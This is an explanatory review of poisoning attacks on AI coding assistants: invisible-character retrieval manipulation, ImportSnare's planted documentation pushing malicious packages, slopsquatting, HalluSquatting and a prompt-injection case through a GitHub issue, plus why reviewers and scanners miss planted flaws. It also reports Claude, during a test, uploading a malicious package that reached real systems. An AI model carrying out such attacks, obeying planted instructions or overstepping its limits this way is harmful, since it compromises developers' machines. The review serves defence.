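An attacker who alters only the request or only the planted code tries many combinations of invisible characters and positions, and keeps those that bring the embeddings of the two texts closer together. This requires unlimited use of the victim's embedding model, but not access to its internals. An attacker who alters both texts can skip this trial and error, because putting the same invisible character throughout both makes their embeddings similar.

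The table shows how often the planted code reached the top five.

| Planted code | Only the request altered | Only the code altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, downloads and runs a remote script | 23% | 17% | 100% |
| Java, downloads and runs a remote script | 99.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Python, four snippets with different flaws | 2–44% | 2–17% | 100% |

Altering the request was usually more effective than altering the planted code, which left the sound code as close to the request as before. Altering the request moved it away from all the sound code at once. The higher figures for altered code may overstate the effect of the alteration, because one of the four flawed snippets already ranked well for many requests beforehand. The collections held only 239 to 424 sound snippets, so reaching the top five was much easier than it would be in a real knowledge base.

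The planted code did not always reach the finished program. With both sides altered, it appeared in 43% to 98% of programs when the prompt held one example, and in 9% to 55% when it held five. With only the code altered, it appeared in at most 8%. The prompts also made copying more likely. In two of the three datasets, they described the retrieved code as "trusted and fully safe" and told the model to include every snippet and write nothing new, instructions that few real assistants would have.

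In a separate test, Stambolic and colleagues took pairs of Java programs, one safe and one vulnerable, that differed only in small parts. The embedding model placed the request closer to the safe version in about 80% of the pairs, partly because another model had written the requests from the safe versions. After the researchers added two or three invisible characters to the request, the vulnerable version was closer in most cases. An attacker whose code already fits the task may therefore need to add only a few such characters to the request to get that code retrieved.

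### How much access each attack needs

An attacker who can only publish code can also influence the ranking by renaming variables and functions. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose new names that made a piece of code more similar to a chosen request without changing what the code does. In one example, the similarity between a function that writes astronomy files and the request "fastest way to load data" rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on CodeT5+, the small model they used to choose the names, and from 0.02 to 0.47 on a model about 60 times larger. The method also worked on Voyage-code-3, a commercial embedding model whose internals are not public. So the attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim uses, but does have to guess the request.

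| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned entry (Gadey and colleagues) | To publish code for a task they can predict | Top three for all 85 matching requests |
| Renamed variables (Wang and colleagues) | To publish code and run any suitable embedding model | Lowered mean reciprocal rank by up to 0.77 |
| Invisible characters in code | To publish code and use the victim's embedding model freely | Top five for 0–17% of requests |
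| Invisible characters in code and request | The same, plus a way to alter what the developer types | Top five for every request |
| Backdoored retriever | To publish code and get the victim to install a tampered model | Top five for 37–51% of requests with the chosen word |

The test conditions differed too much to compare the percentages directly. But an attacker who can predict the task seems to gain little from tampering with the search, since ordinary code written for that task already ranks high. A backdoored retriever is more useful to an attacker who can't predict the task and wants to affect many different requests.

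### Checking the embedding model

A team can protect itself against a swapped model by recording the exact version it has tested and refusing any other. Models on Hugging Face are Git repositories, so each version has its own commit identifier, and a team can fetch by that identifier or keep its own copy. This doesn't detect a backdoor that was in the model from the start, so it's also safer to use the original developer's release than a stranger's improved version. Keyword search such as BM25 has no trained weights to tamper with.

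The backdoor might also show up in search logs. The test by Li and colleagues used about one request per function and returned ten results per request, so the average function appeared in about ten result lists. The ten poisoned functions must have averaged more than 110 lists each for "given" requests alone. A team could look for functions that keep appearing for unrelated requests, or compare the results with those of an independent retriever. But some harmless functions also appear for many unrelated requests, and nobody has published a test of either check against this attack.

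### Cleaning text before indexing

Stambolic and colleagues call removing invisible characters an effective defence, but they did not test it. The reasoning is sound, because removing every added character restores the original text and therefore its original vector. The system has to clean requests as well as code, and the filter has to cover every character the attacker used.

Tests on other tasks support this. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that cleaning restored the text and the accuracy of tools that detect AI-written text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested web pages with instructions hidden among invisible characters. Cleaning cut the attack's success rate from 23% to 8% and added less than 0.5% to the response time. However, of the attacks that still succeeded across all the paper's tests, 31% involved invisible or look-alike characters inside code blocks,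 which the cleaning could miss. A system that indexes code would need to clean those blocks.

The usual method, a Unicode conversion called NFKC, replaces variant forms of a character with a plain one but leaves many invisible characters in place. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) therefore also removes every character that Unicode classifies as a format character. That category doesn't include variation selectors, which are invisible and change how the preceding character looks, so a filter needs to handle them separately.

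Removing too many characters causes other problems, because emoji and some writing systems need invisible characters, and a program's text may legitimately contain them. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, replacing look-alike letters using Unicode's full list made four of nine detectors falsely flag more human writers, while a list of 47 pairs caused no such errors. A team can avoid altering its code by indexing a cleaned copy and keeping the original. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the two versions, logging what the cleaning removed, and requiring approval when suspicious characters appear near code.

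Cleaning won't stop attacks that use visible text. The renamed variables in the tests by Wang and colleagues are spelled with ordinary letters. *EmoRAG* (2025) describes poisoned code with an emoticon in a comment. The search returns this code when a developer types the same emoticon in a request.

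## How does poisoned documentation lead to an attacker's package?

A poisoned entry can also lead the model to import a package that the attacker has published, so that the attacker's own code runs on the developer's machine. The attacks described so far rely instead on a flaw in the code the assistant writes, and to exploit it, someone still has to find the finished program and send it the right input.

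Developers install packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust, and almost anyone can publish there. Installing or compiling a package can run its author's code. Python may run a set-up script when it builds a package from source, npm packages can include installation scripts, and a Rust package can include a program that runs during compilation. Even without these, the package's code runs once the developer's program imports and uses it. This code usually runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read source code, passwords and access keys.

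The import line also looks correct. The attacker's package can pass every call to the genuine library, so the developer's charts or calculations come out as expected. Even a program that fails because the package is missing can help the attacker, since Python's error message names the missing module and the obvious fix is to install it.

### ImportSnare

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tests this attack on retrieval-augmented code generation. The attacker publishes a package under a name such as `matplotlib_safe` and plants documentation that recommends it over matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The attacker can also plant the documentation first and publish the package once the poisoning works.

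Models rarely suggest an unknown package on their own. Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 100 times to complete an import line for a machine-learning package, and it named scikit-learn every time. GPT-4o did so 98 times. The planted text therefore has to override a strong tendency to suggest the usual library.

The attacker starts from sound documents about the library and adds two pieces of text to each. The first is a short string that raises the document's rank in the search. The attacker doesn't know what developers will ask, so they collect sample requests and note which ones retrieve each document. A program then searches for the string Δ that makes the following average as large as possible:

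(1/n) × Σ cos(E(D + Δ), E(qᵢ))

Here D is the document, q₁ to qₙ are the sample requests that retrieved it, and E turns text into a vector. The string can go at the end of any line and is at most 20 tokens long. Like HACKODE's string, it means nothing to a reader.

The second addition is a comment, placed beside the import line, that recommends the attacker's package, for instance as more secure or more stable. Eight language models wrote candidate comments, and the researchers translated them into eight languages. They kept the version that made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model on their own computer, most likely to write the package's name. That likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the name's tokens. If a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the model writes the whole name about 40% of the time. Adding the comment changes the document's vector, so the attacker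 adjusts the ranking string again.

The attacker can't see the target system, so the document must rank well for requests outside the sample and on a retriever other than the attacker's, and the comment must work on a different model.

### How often the models suggested the package

The knowledge bases were collections of programming tasks and code, not library manuals. The Python one combined seven public datasets, including BigCodeBench, MBPP and APPS, and the Rust and JavaScript ones were similar. The attacker saw 80% of the requests, and the researchers tested the attack on the other 20%. Each prompt included ten retrieved documents.

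The attack used 21 planted names, six of them from real malicious packages, to target 17 libraries. These were matplotlib, numpy, pandas, scipy, requests, collections, scikit-learn and seaborn in Python; ndarray, regex, rocket, scraper and serde_json in Rust; and moment, multer, uuid and dompurify in JavaScript.

An attempt counted as a success if the attacker's package appeared in an import statement. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the names, and simple averages over all the names in each language.

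| Library (planted name) | Poisoned entries in the top ten | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (`matplotlib_safe`) | 7.4 | 68 | 10 | 27 | 19 | 26 |
| numpy (`cumpy`) | 4.8 | 19 | 21 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| pandas (`pandas_v2`) | 6.9 | 36 | 38 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
| scikit-learn (`sckit-learn`) | 7.4 | 45 | 39 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| seaborn (`seaborn_safe`) | 6.3 | 33 | 27 | 20 | 27 | 13 |
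| seaborn (`malware_seaborn`) | 6.0 | 53 | 47 | 53 | 27 | 27 |
| regex (`regex_safe`) | 3.9 | 50 | 50 | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| scraper (`rsscraper`) | 9.4 | 63 | 67 | 65 | 47 | 96 |
| uuid (`uuid_safe`) | 1.7 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| *Average of 12 Python names* | *6.0* | *33* | *27* | *17* | *14* | *15* |
| *Average of 5 Rust names* | *6.8* | *39* | *41* | *32* | *24* | *68* |
| *Average of 4 JavaScript names* | *2.3* | *8* | *8* | *4* | *10* | *12* |

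GPT-4 Turbo was the most resistant model, averaging 8% for Python, 17% for Rust and 2% for JavaScript. Llama 3.2 3B, the model used to choose the comments, reached 43%, 57% and 15%.

The paper's abstract reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn. Excluding Llama, the rate exceeds 50% for matplotlib only on GPT-4o mini, and for seaborn only under the name `malware_seaborn`, on two models. The seaborn figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, they come from only 15 test requests.

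For Python, the attack failed mostly at the generation stage, after poisoned documents had reached the prompt. More than seven of the ten documents in the average matplotlib prompt were poisoned, yet GPT-4o imported the attacker's package for only about 6 of 62 requests. Models seem less likely to use an unfamiliar package name than to copy an insecure function, presumably because the genuine name appears so often in their training data. For JavaScript, few poisoned documents reached the prompt in the first place.

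The name `malware_seaborn` did at least as well as `seaborn_safe` on all six models other than Llama, which counts against Ye and colleagues' view that words like "safe" or "robust" work because they sound trustworthy. The results only partly support their suggestion that models correct misspellings and recognise some known malicious names. The misspelled `requstss` failed almost completely, but `sckit-learn`, also misspelled, did well on two models, and the most successful name of all, `rsscraper`, came from a real malicious package.

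The attack can work without optimisation, though less often. When a comment plainly recommended the attacker's package but contained no ranking string, GPT-4o mini imported the package for an average of 13% of Python requests, compared with 33% for the full attack. An attacker with no machine-learning skill could write such a comment.

### How few documents, and how well they transfer

The poisoned documents made up 0.02% to 0.27% of the knowledge base for Python and Rust, and 0.8% to 2.8% for JavaScript. In a separate test with `matplotlib_safe` and DeepSeek-V3, the success rate began to rise once the attacker poisoned about 3% of the documents mentioning matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole collection. Ye and colleagues contrast this ratio, the lowest that worked in their paper, with a minimum of 10% in *PoisonedRAG*. But the planted texts in *PoisonedRAG* were a far smaller share of the knowledge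 base than 10%, so that figure must measure something else. Ye and colleagues argue that getting into the top ten matters more than the ratio, which fits the results of Lin and colleagues.

The attack's success depended heavily on which retriever the victim used. In the main tests, the attacker tuned the ranking string on the victim's own retriever. When the victim used three other retrievers instead, success on GPT-4o mini fell from 36% to between 1% and 30% for pandas, and from 45% to between 0% and 13% for scikit-learn. These lower figures are closer to what the attacker in the threat model could expect, because that attacker can't see the victim's system.

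The researchers also translated the requests into Chinese and French and ran them on DeepSeek-V3. For every name, fewer poisoned documents reached the top ten than with the English requests, but the attack's average success rate rose from 17% in English to 29% in Chinese and 34% in French. Perhaps the model relied more on the documents when the request was not in English, but the researchers didn't test this.

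The set-up also favored the attacker in other ways. The Python requests all came from BigCodeBench, which was also part of the knowledge base, so the sample requests resembled the test requests more closely than a real attacker could arrange. The researchers also describe poisoning existing entries. If they altered these in place rather than adding poisoned copies, the assistant couldn't retrieve the clean originals instead.

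The researchers showed that the attack can work on real products. When given manipulated reference material, Copilot suggested `cumpy` and Cursor suggested `matplotlib_safe`. Tencent's Yuanbao chat assistant, running DeepSeek-R1, recommended a made-up package after the researchers planted a single page. They gave no success rates for these demonstrations.

### Defences tested in the paper

Ye and colleagues tried one defence, having DeepSeek-V3 look for harmful code or suspicious packages in the retrieved documents, the full prompt and the finished answer. It caught some of the attacks. Checking every document took a lot of computation and often missed the poison, while checking only the answer took less but was less accurate. They didn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms.

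They discussed three other defences without testing them. They expected a filter for recommendations to block legitimate advice, and a filter for nonsense strings to wrongly flag ordinary code. They objected to an approved list of packages because it would make developers depend even more on a few popular libraries. That is a drawback for the software ecosystem, but it doesn't make the list less effective against this attack.

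For three Python libraries, standard checking tools found no statistically significant difference in security or quality between code written with poisoned documents and code written with clean ones. Some answers did contain a comment saying that the model had chosen the package because of suggestions it had read. Developers might take such a comment as a warning or as reassurance.

### Agents that installed what the documentation named

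ImportSnare counted import lines and assumed that developers would install the package. An experiment from August 2026 tested the installation step on real systems, using unpoisoned documentation.

Some websites publish llms.txt, a plain text file that summarises the site for AI systems and links to its main pages, often with a longer version called llms-full.txt. Common Crawl notes that crawlers don't have to read llms.txt. According to Mugglehead's *Faulty website documentation could trick artificial intelligence agents into installing malware*, security researcher Alon Hertz examined 8,265 of these files on 6,214 domains belonging to Fortune 500 companies, defence contractors and large technology businesses. He found that 120 of the files, about 1.5%, pointed to software packages or web domains nobody had registered.

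Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*, a news report in Bosnian, reports that the files contained 227 such commands. The researchers registered several of the unclaimed package names and uploaded harmless code that sent a signal to their server when it ran. The first signal came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and several dozen more followed from other large companies and start-ups. Information about the running processes showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were among the agents that had installed the packages.

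TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* attributes the bad package names to outdated, mistaken or AI-invented documentation. The experiment therefore shows that agents install packages named in documentation, even inside large companies, but not that an attacker could plant text in those files. Signing the documentation would not have helped, because the companies had published the errors themselves.

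The experiment gives no success rate, since nobody knows how many agents read the same commands and ignored them. The signals also don't prove that an agent found the name in llms.txt rather than on an ordinary help page with the same mistake. Other evidence suggests that AI crawlers seldom read these files. Common Crawl cites a two-month check of one site's logs that found no visits from four well-known crawlers. But a crawler that collects pages in bulk behaves differently from a coding agent looking up how to install a product.

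Some downloads come from security companies, which automatically install new packages to inspect them. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an incident at Anthropic in which Claude, during a test, found a document telling developers to install a package that was missing from PyPI. Claude registered the name on the real PyPI and uploaded a malicious version. In about an hour, the package reached 15 real systems, including one security company's scanner. Because some downloads come from scanners, the process information in Hertz's experiment matters more than the number of signals.

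Criminals have exploited the same weakness. Clerk, which provides login software, was one company whose llms.txt named an unregistered package. Mondo reports that someone registered the name and used it to distribute real malware. Clerk has since fixed the file, and it is unknown whether anyone was infected.

Attackers have also planted the text that leads an agent to a package. Cline, a coding assistant, had set up a Claude session to sort new issues on its GitHub repository automatically. In January 2026, someone opened an issue there with a title that contained a hidden instruction to install a package. As a result, OpenClaw, an AI agent, was installed with full access on thousands of systems without their owners' consent, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The attack used prompt injection rather than a recommendation in documentation, but it put unwanted software on far more machines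 than Hertz's test did.

### Names that models invent

A model can also suggest a package that doesn't exist without having read about it anywhere. An attacker can exploit this without poisoning a knowledge base, by learning which names models tend to invent and registering one, a practice known as slopsquatting. USENIX explains that the attacker publishes malicious code under that name, and the next person whose assistant invents it is at risk of installing the code.

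The method works only if models repeat the same invented package names, and they often do. *5 AI Coding Tools Invented the Same 127 Fake Packages* (2026), an article from a security vendor, reports on a July 2026 paper in which all five models tested invented the same 127 names. Anyone could still register 53 of them.

Invented names can then end up in documentation. Callahan reports in Forkast that `react-codeshift`, a package name made up by a model, spread into 237 repositories in January 2026 through agent skills, which are files of instructions for doing a task. An assistant that reads one of these files gets the name from a retrieved source, as in ImportSnare, although nobody planted it as an attack. An attacker could exploit the mistake just by registering the name.

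In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from packages to code repositories and skills. Their attack, HalluSquatting, exploits people's habit of referring to a GitHub project by name alone. A developer might ask an agent to clone "librepods" without giving the owner's username, which is part of the address. The agent then has to find the owner or guess. The researchers report that models invented the owner for 92% of recently popular repositories.

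The attacker repeatedly asks models for the address of a popular project's repository, finds the wrong address they give most often, and registers it. The fake repository contains instructions for the agent, such as to run a script that gives the attacker control of the machine. Unlike ordinary slopsquatting, which targets the program the agent writes, this attack targets the agent while it is working.

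Spira and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of coding assistant, model and attack. Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched the attacker's repository in 7 trials and carried out its instructions in 5 of them. Windsurf fetched the repository in every trial and carried out the instructions in 13. Across the coding assistants, the whole attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials. Requests to install a skill were riskier. OpenClaw and two similar agents fetched the fake skill in at least 8 of 10 trials, and the attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of trials.

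### Four defences for packages

**An approved list** lets developers and agents install only packages that someone has already checked. It would have stopped `matplotlib_safe`, the packages in Hertz's experiment and any newly registered package with an invented name, unless someone had added the bad name to the list. The company has to enforce the list when a package is installed, for instance by letting machines download only from its own registry. If the list is only in the model's prompt, the poisoned text can contradict it. A package list also doesn't control cloning from GitHub or running a script from a website, so it would not have stopped HalluSquatting or the unregistered domains in the llms.txt files.

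**A registry lookup** checks whether a package exists. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* examines such checks during code generation, with the agent connected to a validation service. The lookup catches an invented name that nobody has registered, and the companies in Hertz's sample could have run the same check on their own documentation. But once an attacker registers the name, the lookup finds a real package and the name passes. ImportSnare's package would also pass once the attacker had published it. A better check would also cover the package's age, publisher and number of users.

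**A waiting period**, which some package managers already offer, blocks any package version published too recently, for example within the past seven days. It would have blocked the first installation in Hertz's experiment, which came within an hour, and the package that Claude uploaded, which was online for only about an hour. The delay gives scanners time to find malware and registries time to remove it. It is weaker against ImportSnare, because a patient attacker can publish the package early and plant the documentation after the wait. A malicious update to a harmless package would also have to wait, but few people may be examining an obscure package during that time.

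**Requiring confirmation** means that an agent can't install anything until a person approves it. In Hertz's experiment, this would have given someone a chance to stop the installation, although a person who saw a command from the company's own documentation might well have approved it. ImportSnare assumes that developers install the package themselves after seeing an error, so they have in effect already confirmed it. The approval request would be more useful if it showed when the package first appeared, who published it and which document recommended it. For a cloned repository, it would need to show the repository's owner next to the owner of the best-known project with the same name.

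## Why do reviewers and code scanners miss the resulting flaws?

Code written from a poisoned example usually does what the developer asked for, so ordinary tests pass. Often the flaw is also a missing check, and a reader can only notice that it's missing by knowing that it should be there. This function fetches an invoice for a logged-in customer:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
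    if invoice.owner != user:
        raise Forbidden()
    return invoice
```

This is the same function without the authorisation check:

```python
def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(invoice_id)
    return invoice
```

The second version lets any customer read any other customer's invoice by changing the number in the request (CWE-862, missing authorisation). No line in it is wrong, because the flaw is an omission. Both versions return Alice's invoice when a developer logs in as Alice and asks for it. They differ only when someone logged in as Alice asks for Bob's. A test for that would catch the flaw, but a developer who thought to write it would probably have already noticed the missing check.

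Nobody can tell from the shorter function's code alone whether it is safe. The code that calls it may already have checked who owns the invoice, and if the function fetched public notices instead of invoices, it wouldn't need that check.

Functional tests miss accidental flaws too. On BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write web application backends, roughly half of the programs that worked correctly were still exploitable, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026).

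### Developers with a poisoned assistant

The most direct evidence on developers comes from a study done when assistants were much weaker. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave 30 professional developers three short Python tasks: encrypting social security numbers, fetching student records from a database, and looking up a domain's internet address by running a system command. Ten developers used a tool that wrote code from a description, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had poisoned the model behind both tools through its training data and didn't tell the participants.

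The table shows the share of developers whose code had each flaw. The figures in brackets are the share who got the flaw by accepting a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | Code generator | Code completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
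| Operating-system command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers using the code generator accepted the poisoned suggestion in 33 of 40 cases. All the finished programs worked, and the only developer who didn't finish was working on the encryption task without an AI tool. The poison made no difference to how many developers introduced SQL injection flaws, because nine of the ten without a tool made the same mistake.

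The 70% figure for command injection may be slightly low. One of the three developers whose code was counted as secure had blocked only two special characters, and a system shell accepts others that can do the same damage.

Most developers who had the generator skimmed its code and checked that it gave the expected output. Security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight specialists with an AI tool used a secure encryption key, compared with two of the twelve other developers. One specialist said he was too rushed to think about security.

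With ten people in each group, these percentages are rough. Participants had little reason to care about code they would never use, and might check more carefully at work. The poison was in the model's weights rather than a knowledge base, but a developer sees the same kind of suggestion either way.

Two of the more careful developers worked in ways that might help others. One worked out her own approach to the third task before looking at any suggestion, because she had found that the tool's answer stopped her from considering alternatives. The other kept asking the tool for more secure code. Oh and colleagues recommend training developers to check suggestions for security as well as function. Their accompanying survey suggests that many would need this training, since only 8% of 238 participants, mostly students, found the flaws in both of the short code samples they were shown.

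### Code review by people

A colleague who reviews the code later has more distance from it, but may not be looking for security problems. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a dataset of security-related reviews, cites earlier research in which only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, addressed security. That figure isn't a detection rate, because some changes have no security problem to discuss. Another study it cites found that reviewers often flagged race conditions and resource leaks but missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two of the flaws that Gadey and colleagues planted. Recent measurements of how often human reviewers catch planted flaws are scarce.

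There is better evidence on how much code people still review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 196,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging, at one software company. Its chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

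The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated AI review grew from 19% of pull requests to 84%.

After allowing for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The decline came from the volume of code, so it affected everything the company wrote, not just the AI-written changes.

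The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise, which the researchers take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But teams mostly revert code that causes trouble, and the shorter `get_invoice` would cause none until someone exploited it. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its reviewers probably faced a steeper increase than most.

Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined about 2,100 AI-related repositories on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did have a trace, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate was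 below 30%.

Adding more reviewers may not help much. A study of 3,126 open-source projects, summarised in *SeRe*, found that thorough reviews were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference. The advice from He and colleagues is that companies set targets for the depth of review and decide in advance which changes can go without a human reviewer. For the attacks described here, a sensible rule would be to always have a person review code that handles logins, permissions or outside input.

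### Static analysers

The simplest static analysers report any code that matches a dangerous pattern, such as a call to `gets` or a database query made by joining strings. The shorter `get_invoice` contains no such pattern. A rule could require an ownership check after every database lookup, but it would also flag every lookup of public data.

Data-flow analysis instead looks for taint chains, so it relies on definitions of which functions are sources, sinks or checks. This works well for many cases of SQL injection. It doesn't help with `get_invoice`, where the invoice number is harmless as data and the lookup handles it correctly. The code breaks the business rule that customers may see only their own invoices, and nobody has supplied that rule to the analyser.

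Unfamiliar functions can cause an analyser to raise false alarms or miss flaws. In the file-download example from Gadey and colleagues, the poisoned version replaced `securityCheck` with `trim`. An analyser that doesn't recognise `securityCheck` as a safety check might warn about both versions, and a developer who has learned to dismiss the warning on the safe version may also dismiss it on the poisoned one. If the input instead passes through a library function whose code the analyser can't inspect, the analyser may lose track of the input and report nothing. According to *QASecClaw* (2026), most of these tools are deliberately designed to favour false alarms over missed flaws, so they may report SQL injection even when the program has already made the input safe.

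Code scanners have performed poorly in recent tests on real vulnerabilities. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) ran three widely used analysers on 20,000 versions of C and C++ projects, half from before a security fix and half from after it. The table shows how often each tool gave at least one warning in the files that the fix changed.

| Analyser | Vulnerable versions with a warning | Fixed versions with a warning |
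|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 21% | 21% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10% | 5% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 9% | 9% |
| Semgrep | 47% | 48% |

Except for the 2024 release of Infer, the tools warned about fixed code at least as often as about vulnerable code. The left-hand column also overstates detection, because it counts warnings about any problem in the vulnerable files. In the projects where a tool's score had dropped most between years, Tang and colleagues found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL warnings and 2 of 620 Infer warnings touched a line that the fix had changed. Those projects were extreme cases, so the usual share may be higher. Some warnings on fixed code may also be correct, since a file can contain a second flaw.

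The comparison is a hard test for the tools because a vulnerable file and its fixed version are often nearly identical. The test is relevant to poisoning because a poisoned function can be just as close to its secure original.

The analysers did better on code written by AI. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people checked each generated program for one particular flaw and found it in 39%. CodeQL detected 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep 54%, but about a third of CodeQL's warnings and half of Semgrep's were wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free edition of Semgrep found none of the four known vulnerabilities in four WordPress plugins, though it reported 19 other issues. A method based on a language model found three of the four.

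Teams can improve these results by adapting the analyser to their own code. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes changing CodeQL's Java rules to account for recurring causes of false alarms, which removed 82% of the false alarms the researchers had reviewed. They had designed the changes around those same alarms, so the gain on other projects will probably be smaller. Running several analysers together finds more flaws, but one study cited in *SeRe* found that 76% of the combined warnings were irrelevant.

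To catch missing authorisation, a team can turn its business rule into a pattern that a scanner can check. For example, the rule might require every function that answers a web request either to call the project's permission check or to appear on a short list of public functions. This would catch a function with no check, but not one that checks for the wrong permission.

A clean result can mean that the analyser never examined the relevant code, so it also helps to read its logs. In tests by Tang and colleagues, 79% of Semgrep's scans had parsing errors or timeouts, yet Semgrep reported every scan as successful.

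### AI reviewers

A language model can infer from names and surrounding code, for example, that customers should see only their own invoices, so it may catch flaws that fixed rules can't express. But *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (2025) reports that in early tests, Copilot's review feature made fewer than 20 comments across seven deliberately vulnerable datasets with hundreds of documented flaws, and most of those comments were about spelling or style.

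Newer reviewers do far better on a different test. In *CyberDual* (2026), AI attackers planted working vulnerabilities during real software maintenance, and AI agents reviewed the changes. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. These figures cover only harmful changes, so they don't measure how often the same agents would reject sound ones.

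Many misses had simple causes. In one group of attacks, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol never looked at the planted lines in more than a third of the cases they missed. In another group, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of attacks when it didn't build or run the code and 94% when it did. It may have chosen to run the code in easier cases, but requiring a reviewer to read every changed line and run the program still seems worthwhile. In the first group, adding a second reviewer also helped, because the three models mostly missed different attacks.

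Models can often recognise flaws in code they wrote themselves. For *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers used a mathematical solver to prove that 89 AI-written programs were vulnerable, then asked each model to review its own work. The models identified 70 of them. Because all 89 were vulnerable, a model that flagged every program would have scored perfectly.

### Misleading comments

An AI reviewer also reads the code's comments, which may include false safety claims that the code-writing model copied from a poisoned entry. The evidence on whether such claims mislead reviewers is mixed. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 100 code samples with different kinds of misleading comments, such as claims that a security team had already audited the code. The comments had no significant effect on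 the leading models, according to a summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) got the opposite result in *ALIBI*. Their comments made four AI vulnerability detectors accept more than 90% of the flawed functions they judged, all of which had the same type of memory error. The attacker read the detector's explanation, wrote a false claim aimed at the assumption behind its verdict, and revised the claim if it failed. An attack counted as successful if any one of up to 60 attempts worked.

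The two results could differ because of this persistence or because of the models, since the detectors in *ALIBI* ran on GPT-4o or smaller models. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that a simple, unrevised comment had much less effect, which suggests that persistence matters. Someone poisoning a knowledge base would find it harder to persist in this way. They could practise on a copy of the detector, but they don't know exactly what code the assistant will write or whether it will keep the comment.

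Information outside the code can also sway a reviewer. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* reports that all eight models tested changed some verdicts on identical code when told who had written it, how to approach the review or what an earlier scan had found. Verdicts on flaws that require reasoning about what the code means were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as verdicts on flaws with a recognisable pattern. Missing checks belong to the more susceptible group. Alarming information made the models flag more code, both vulnerable and sound, so telling a reviewer to be suspicious mainly replaces missed flaws with false alarms.

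Telling a detector to ignore comments gave limited protection in tests by Wu and Nita-Rotaru. Giving the detector a separate analysis of the code with the comments removed worked substantially better, as did having another model delete any claim that the visible code doesn't support. They advise against deleting every comment, because earlier studies found that honest comments help models detect vulnerabilities.

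## Can retrieved code be scanned before the model sees it?

A filter on the knowledge base would have to find a planted flaw only once, in the poisoned entry, whereas a reviewer has to find it in every program that copies it. The system can run the filter when it adds an entry to the index or when a search returns the entry. But the filter relies on much the same tools as a reviewer and usually has less code to examine.

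### At indexing or at retrieval

Nobody is waiting for an answer while code is being indexed, so the filter can use slow tools or pass doubtful entries to a person. If a language model took two seconds to judge each function (an invented figure), it would need just under seven hours for the 12,138 entries in the knowledge base that Gadey and colleagues poisoned, and much less if it judged many at once. After that, the system has to scan new and changed entries as they arrive, and it should rescan everything when the tool improves.

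A filter that runs at retrieval scans only the entries about to enter the prompt. Scanning at this stage is the only option when an assistant searches the live web or reads files with grep, because there is no index to clean. The filter can also use the developer's request, which may help it judge whether a function will handle untrusted input. But the developer has to wait for the scan. In tests by Gadey and colleagues, a request took 5.2 seconds on average. Judging three entries one after another, at two seconds each, would more than double that.

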